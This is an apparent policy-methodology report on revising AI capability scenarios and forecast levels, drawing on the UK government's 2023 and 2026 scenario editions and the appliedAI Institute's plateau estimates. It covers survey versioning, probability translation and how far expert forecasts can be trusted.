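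The UK's Department of Health and Social Care sorted its feedback formally when it adapted the government scenarios. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector about whether its versions were credible and complete, then anonymised the transcripts and coded them by theme. The labour ministry could use the six problems in the table as its codes. The department used the interviews to sharpen the scenarios but kept their underlying logic. This kept its work compatible with that of other departments, but it also prevented the department from making some changes itself. If an interviewee had pointed out a missing capability level, for example, the department would have had to pass the comment on to the scenarios' owners.

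### How the UK government revised its scenarios

A designer can compare the two editions of the British scenarios to see what changed. The 2023 edition, published as the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), drew on more than 70 experts and had to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The team listed 27 uncertainties about AI and sorted them into five groups: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It described two opposite extremes for each group, which gives 32 combinations.

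The team then checked every extreme against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13, and the team chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. The vote is therefore some evidence of which futures experts found worth comparing, but not of which they thought likely or whether they could tell the levels apart. The team acknowledged that two extremes per uncertainty were unrealistically simple, and it scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5.

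For the 2026 edition, 16 outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice, and 13 departments and agencies took part in workshops. The Government Office for Science judged that the five uncertainties still covered the main questions, but in response to peer review it separated labour displacement from adoption, moved constraints into capability, and gave some factors clearer names.

The 2023 scale for use combined adoption with job losses, and the scenario *AI Disrupts the Workforce* scored only 3 on it. Its successor, *Transformation Economy*, scores 5 for adoption because many firms would have to adopt AI before it displaced so many workers. Displacement is scored separately, at 4.

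The scale for ownership, access and constraints had a similar fault. A score at its open end meant that small companies and volunteers could build leading systems and that chips and data were plentiful. But the scenario *Unpredictable Advanced AI* had the maximum score of 5 for open access, even though chips were scarce and new data was running short. Volunteer developers succeeded in it by building systems that needed less of both. The scenario was coherent, but the scale could not describe it because one score covered both who controls AI and how plentiful chips and data are.

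Moving constraints into capability fixed that problem but created a smaller one. The description of the lowest level on the new capability scale begins with "Constraints slow progress", which gives a cause as well as a level. Progress could also slow because investors lose interest, leaving AI just as capable for a different reason. The two scenarios at this level already have different causes: in *Slow Burn*, limited computing power, weak data and the limits of current designs slow progress, while in *Open Frontier*, a geopolitical conflict cuts off the supply of chips. It would be better to leave the cause to the scenario, so that experts can agree that AI has reached a level without agreeing why.

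The sixth factor also doubles the number of possible combinations, from 32 to 64. A team that splits an axis should therefore recheck the combinations it discarded, since one that seemed incoherent when jobs and adoption shared a scale may make sense once they are separate.

### What changed in the capability levels

The two editions describe capability very differently, although both score it from 1 to 5.

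| | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point | AI improves gradually, answers requests under human oversight and does not improve itself | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones and is not fully reliable |
| Highest point | Initial AGI, which acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, learns from mistakes and produces breakthroughs |
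| Scores of the five scenarios | 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 |

AI progress is the best explanation for the new lowest level. The Government Office for Science describes how AI has developed since 2023 from passive chatbots into agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with little help. Existing systems already do more than answer requests, which rules out a future in which AI does only that. In 2023, agents that could plan a long task and divide it into steps belonged to a scenario with the top capability score. In 2026, teams of agents that plan, delegate and check each other's work appear at the lowest level, though people still sometimes have to step in.

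The middle of the scale has moved as well. Both editions define AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. In 2023, "initial AGI" was the top of the scale. In 2026, AI at the middle level arguably meets the same definition, because it matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. Other features of the old top level, such as AI setting its own goals, are still above the middle level, where people usually direct the AI. No system had clearly passed the old top level by 2026, so its replacement reflects both progress already made and a judgement about what a demanding future should contain.

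An annex to the 2026 edition gives reasons for many of the other changes but does not say whether reviewers asked for them.

| Change in 2026 | Reason given | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement separated from adoption | How widely people use AI differs from how it affects jobs | Peer review |
| Constraints moved into capability | They are more directly connected | Peer review |
| Lowest capability level raised | Scores are relative to AI's current state | AI progress, judging by the descriptions |
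| Scenario with many competing developers lowered from capability 3 to 1 | It should represent a slowdown | Not stated |
| *Augmented Growth* added | The set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities | Not stated |
| Two scenarios with very advanced AI merged | They overlapped | Not stated |

The two merged scenarios both scored 5 for capability and both dealt with AI that does not act as people intend, but they were four points apart on access and three points apart on both safety and use. *Take-Off*, which replaced them, scores 2 for access, and the only 2026 scenario with fully open access has the lowest capability score. The 2023 scenarios included one for a security official worried about very capable AI that anyone can download, but the 2026 scenarios do not. Before merging two scenarios that share a capability level, a designer should compare their scores on everything else.

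Readers could also mistake the fall from 3 to 1 in the capability score for the scenario with many competing developers for a move to weaker technology. AI at the new lowest level writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. A department that tested a policy against capability level 1 in the 2023 edition has therefore not tested it against level 1 in the 2026 edition. All five scenarios have new names, so readers can tell that they have changed, but because the scale still runs from 1 to 5, readers may assume that each level means what it did in 2023.

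The revision also left no scenario for a stall that began in 2026, because progress in both slower scenarios continues until 2028 before slowing down. The task length that anchors the lowest level may also soon be out of date. According to the annex on capability, AI at that level completes software and similar tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's estimate for February 2026 was already 12 hours, or one and a half working days, and the office mentions early signs of week-long tasks. The level's limits on reliability and open-ended work may hold for longer.

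### When a level is only unlikely

The British team raised its lowest level, partly because it considered AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The appliedAI Institute kept a very low level, a plateau, even though in August 2026 it put the chance of one over the next 36 months at 5%. It uses the plateau as a lower boundary, to show the least effect Europe should expect and the least it should do.

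The institute bases its probabilities on four technical drivers: new AI designs, agents that work independently, the automation of AI research and programming, and robotics. It justifies the 5% with measurable progress on all four, more than $600 billion of investment in 2026, and its claim that no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation. Investment is weak evidence, because companies can spend more and get less for it. And a researcher who rejects stagnation could still expect the institute's plateau, in which AI continues to become somewhat cheaper and more reliable.

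A misplaced threshold could also be mistaken for a wrong probability. The institute lists scores that remain below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems, as one sign of a plateau. Yet it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think has already reached 84.6%. Someone who applied that sign literally would give the plateau almost no chance, while someone who considered only whether AI will improve much from here might give it 5% or 20%. The institute should move the threshold before it asks anyone to revise the probability.

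The institute also lists eight events that would make it re-estimate the probabilities. Five would favour accelerated progress, such as more than 50,000 humanoid robots in commercial use. Two would favour a plateau, namely a major safety incident and persistent failures that developers cannot fix. The effect of the eighth, a geopolitical disruption, would depend on circumstances. The list omits what may be the clearest evidence for a plateau, a year in which leading systems barely improve, although the institute mentions diminishing returns elsewhere. A safety incident might slow adoption without making AI less capable, but the projections are supposed to differ only in technical progress.

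Another event on the list is several AI companies reporting that AI writes most of their research code. The institute already cites press reports that AI generates most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether this counts depends on what "research code" means, so a trigger must be worded as carefully as a level.

A level with a 5% probability can still be worth keeping if it would change a decision. Eight of the institute's measures, including an expansion of European computing capacity, are worthwhile only if AI progress does not plateau. If the institute dropped the plateau level, these eight would look as safe as the 20 it recommends under any projection, and officials would no longer see which measures depend on further progress.

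Suppose such an expansion costs €10 billion and returns €12 billion if AI keeps improving, but nothing if it reaches a plateau. With a 5% chance of a plateau, the expected return is 0.95 × 12, or €11.4 billion, so the expansion is worthwhile. In general, with cost *C* and return *B*, the decision changes when the probability of a plateau exceeds

1 − *C*/*B*

In this case the threshold is about 17%. A ministry that trusts the 5% completely can go ahead without considering the plateau further. But if other informed people put the probability at 20%, the ministry needs the plateau level, because the disagreement affects whether it should spend the money.

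The ministry can drop a level if no decision would change even when the level is given the highest probability a well-informed critic would defend. It can also drop a level that has become impossible, such as a future in which AI in 2030 only answers requests. The case for dropping is stronger in a survey that asks for detailed forecasts at every level. By the variance test, the boundary between plateau and continued pace matters as much as the one between continued and accelerated pace only if outcomes differ about 2.3 times as much across it. A reasonable compromise is to keep asking for the unlikely level's probability, which takes one number, but stop asking what growth and employment would be if it happened.

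### What a revision costs a repeated survey

A department that uses scenarios for a single workshop can revise them easily. Revision is riskier for a survey that asks the same experts the same question every year, because a change in the answers may come from the new wording instead of new beliefs. The organiser also owes earlier respondents a fair assessment of their predictions. If experts predicted in 2026 how a panel would classify AI at the end of 2030, that panel will need the 2026 descriptions, even if the survey has replaced them twice since.

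A question about the next 36 months is revised each time it is repeated, even in the same words, because the period it covers moves. This is easy to overlook. The appliedAI Institute asks such a question, and its 5% from August 2026 covers the period to August 2029. If it asked again a year later, the answers would cover the period to August 2030, and a higher probability of accelerated progress might reflect only the later end date. Asking about a fixed date avoids this.

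Every set of levels should have a version number, which should appear with every result. A correction that leaves all classifications unchanged can count as a minor version, say from 1.0 to 1.1. A change that could move a system from one level to another makes it version 2.0. The organiser can check which kind a change is by having a few panellists sort the same descriptions of AI systems under both versions. Even a small edit can be a major revision, as when Karger and colleagues dropped "in 2025" from their reliability condition.

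When a major revision is necessary, the organiser can ask the old and new questions together for one round. Suppose the ministry has three levels and raises the boundary between slow and moderate progress, so some futures that counted as moderate now count as slow. The panel's average probabilities are as follows.

| Survey round | Version | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
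| 2027 | 1.0 | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| 2027 | 2.0 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| 2026, translated | 2.0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

On the old version of the question, slow progress fell from 30% to 20% in 2027. The new version put it at 42%, 22 points higher. If the ministry had asked only the new version that year, slow progress would have appeared to rise by 12 points, and journalists might have reported that experts had become more pessimistic about AI.

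The combined round also provides a rule for translating the old answers. In 2027, 22 of the 55 points for moderate progress moved to slow progress under the new version, which is 40%. Applying the same share to 2026 moves 20 of the 50 points, so slow progress becomes 50% and moderate progress 30%. On the new scale, slow progress has therefore fallen from 50% to 42%. With more levels, the same rule is

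*q*ⱼ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · *t*ᵢⱼ

where *p*ᵢ is the old probability of level *i*, *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of old level *i* that belongs to new level *j*, and *q*ⱼ is the translated probability.

The translation assumes that the 40% share was also right a year earlier, in 2026. If experts expected less of AI then, more of their moderate futures probably lay near the lower boundary, which would make the true share higher. Slow progress would have risen on the new scale only if the 2026 share had been below 24%, so the conclusion that it did not rise is fairly safe. Such conclusions become less safe the further back the ministry applies the rule, and errors accumulate after a second revision.

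Forecasts that assume a level need separate treatment, because redefining the levels can change them even when nobody's views have changed. Suppose the panel expects annual growth of 2.0% under slow progress and 2.8% under moderate progress on the old version. The new version moves some futures, with expected growth of 2.4%, from moderate to slow. These futures had the lowest growth in the moderate group and have the highest in the slow group, so the forecast rises for both, to about 2.2% for slow progress and 3.1% for moderate progress. Expected growth overall is the same. Medical statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. Reclassifying patients can make survival appear to improve at every stage of a disease. The ministry should therefore ask for growth under both versions in the combined round, or start a new series.

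In a combined round, someone who has just answered the old question may adjust the new answer to look consistent, so half of the panel should see the new version first. The ministry should also compare only people who answered in both years, since panels lose members and the replacements may have different views. Each combined round roughly doubles the length of the question, so it is better to collect comments for a year or two and make all the changes at once. A factual contradiction should be fixed sooner, but a brief correction with a new minor version number will usually be enough.

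### How far to trust experts on placement

Experts supply most of the feedback on any set of levels, but their judgement is better for some purposes than others. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, what experts would find surprising is a poor basis for placing the top boundary.

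Suppose the labour ministry asks its panel to set the rapid level so that AI has only a 10% chance of reaching it by 2030, and the panel chooses the ability to complete projects that take a person six months. If the panel has underestimated progress and the true chance is 50%, the level meant to describe an unlikely future describes one that is as likely as not. No level then covers faster progress, which may be what strains the ministry's plans. The ministry would discover this only as 2030 approached.

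The ministry can avoid the problem by placing the boundary where its own decision would change. If it would need an income-support scheme once AI could do most office work without direction, the level should begin there, whether the panel gives it a 5% or a 50% chance. Evidence that experts underestimate progress is then a reason to raise the level's probability but not to move the boundary. The ministry can also check the levels by extending recent trends to 2030. If AI would reach the top level just by continuing at its present pace, the set probably needs a higher one.

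The evidence of underestimation also has limits, because AI can improve faster on benchmarks than in ordinary work. The appliedAI Institute reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of using computer applications, rose from 12% or less to 73% in about a year, passing the human score of 72%. It also asks whether clean test conditions and well-defined tasks make AI look readier for real workplaces than it is. An expert who was badly wrong about the score could still be right about how many clerks AI will be able to replace by 2030. And a capability forecast that is too low is little evidence of whether that person's employment forecast is too low or too high.

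Choosing the most optimistic experts instead would not solve the problem. The institute partly bases its 45% for accelerated progress on the timelines of people who lead AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They have seen unreleased systems, which is an advantage, but they also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress.

A panel's record is a better guide. If its members have given ranges for 20 benchmark scores that are now known, about two of the results should lie above the 90th percentile of the panel's forecasts. If the panel is well calibrated and the results are independent, the chance of six or more doing so is about 1%. The results are not entirely independent, because one strong new model can raise many scores at once, so the ministry should treat six as a warning, not proof, that the panel's forecasts are too low. It could then publish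 the panel's probabilities alongside a set adjusted for past errors, so that readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

Poor forecasts don't make experts less useful for judging whether the levels are clear. If four panellists read "a day's work" in four ways, the phrase is ambiguous. The British reviewers who wanted labour displacement separated from adoption did not need to know how many jobs AI would eliminate to notice that one score was used to measure both.

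Experts can also point out a missing future without knowing how likely it is. A specialist in chip supply may think of a shortage that stalls AI progress for three years, and a security researcher may remember the downloadable advanced systems that are no longer in the British set. This works only if the panel is varied, which is a reason to keep a sceptic on it even after several wrong forecasts, while giving that person's probabilities less weight than their comments.

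Forecasting skill also matters little for judging whether AI has already crossed a boundary, because that is a question about the present. The ministry should ask people who have tested current systems on the kind of work the level describes, and request their results.
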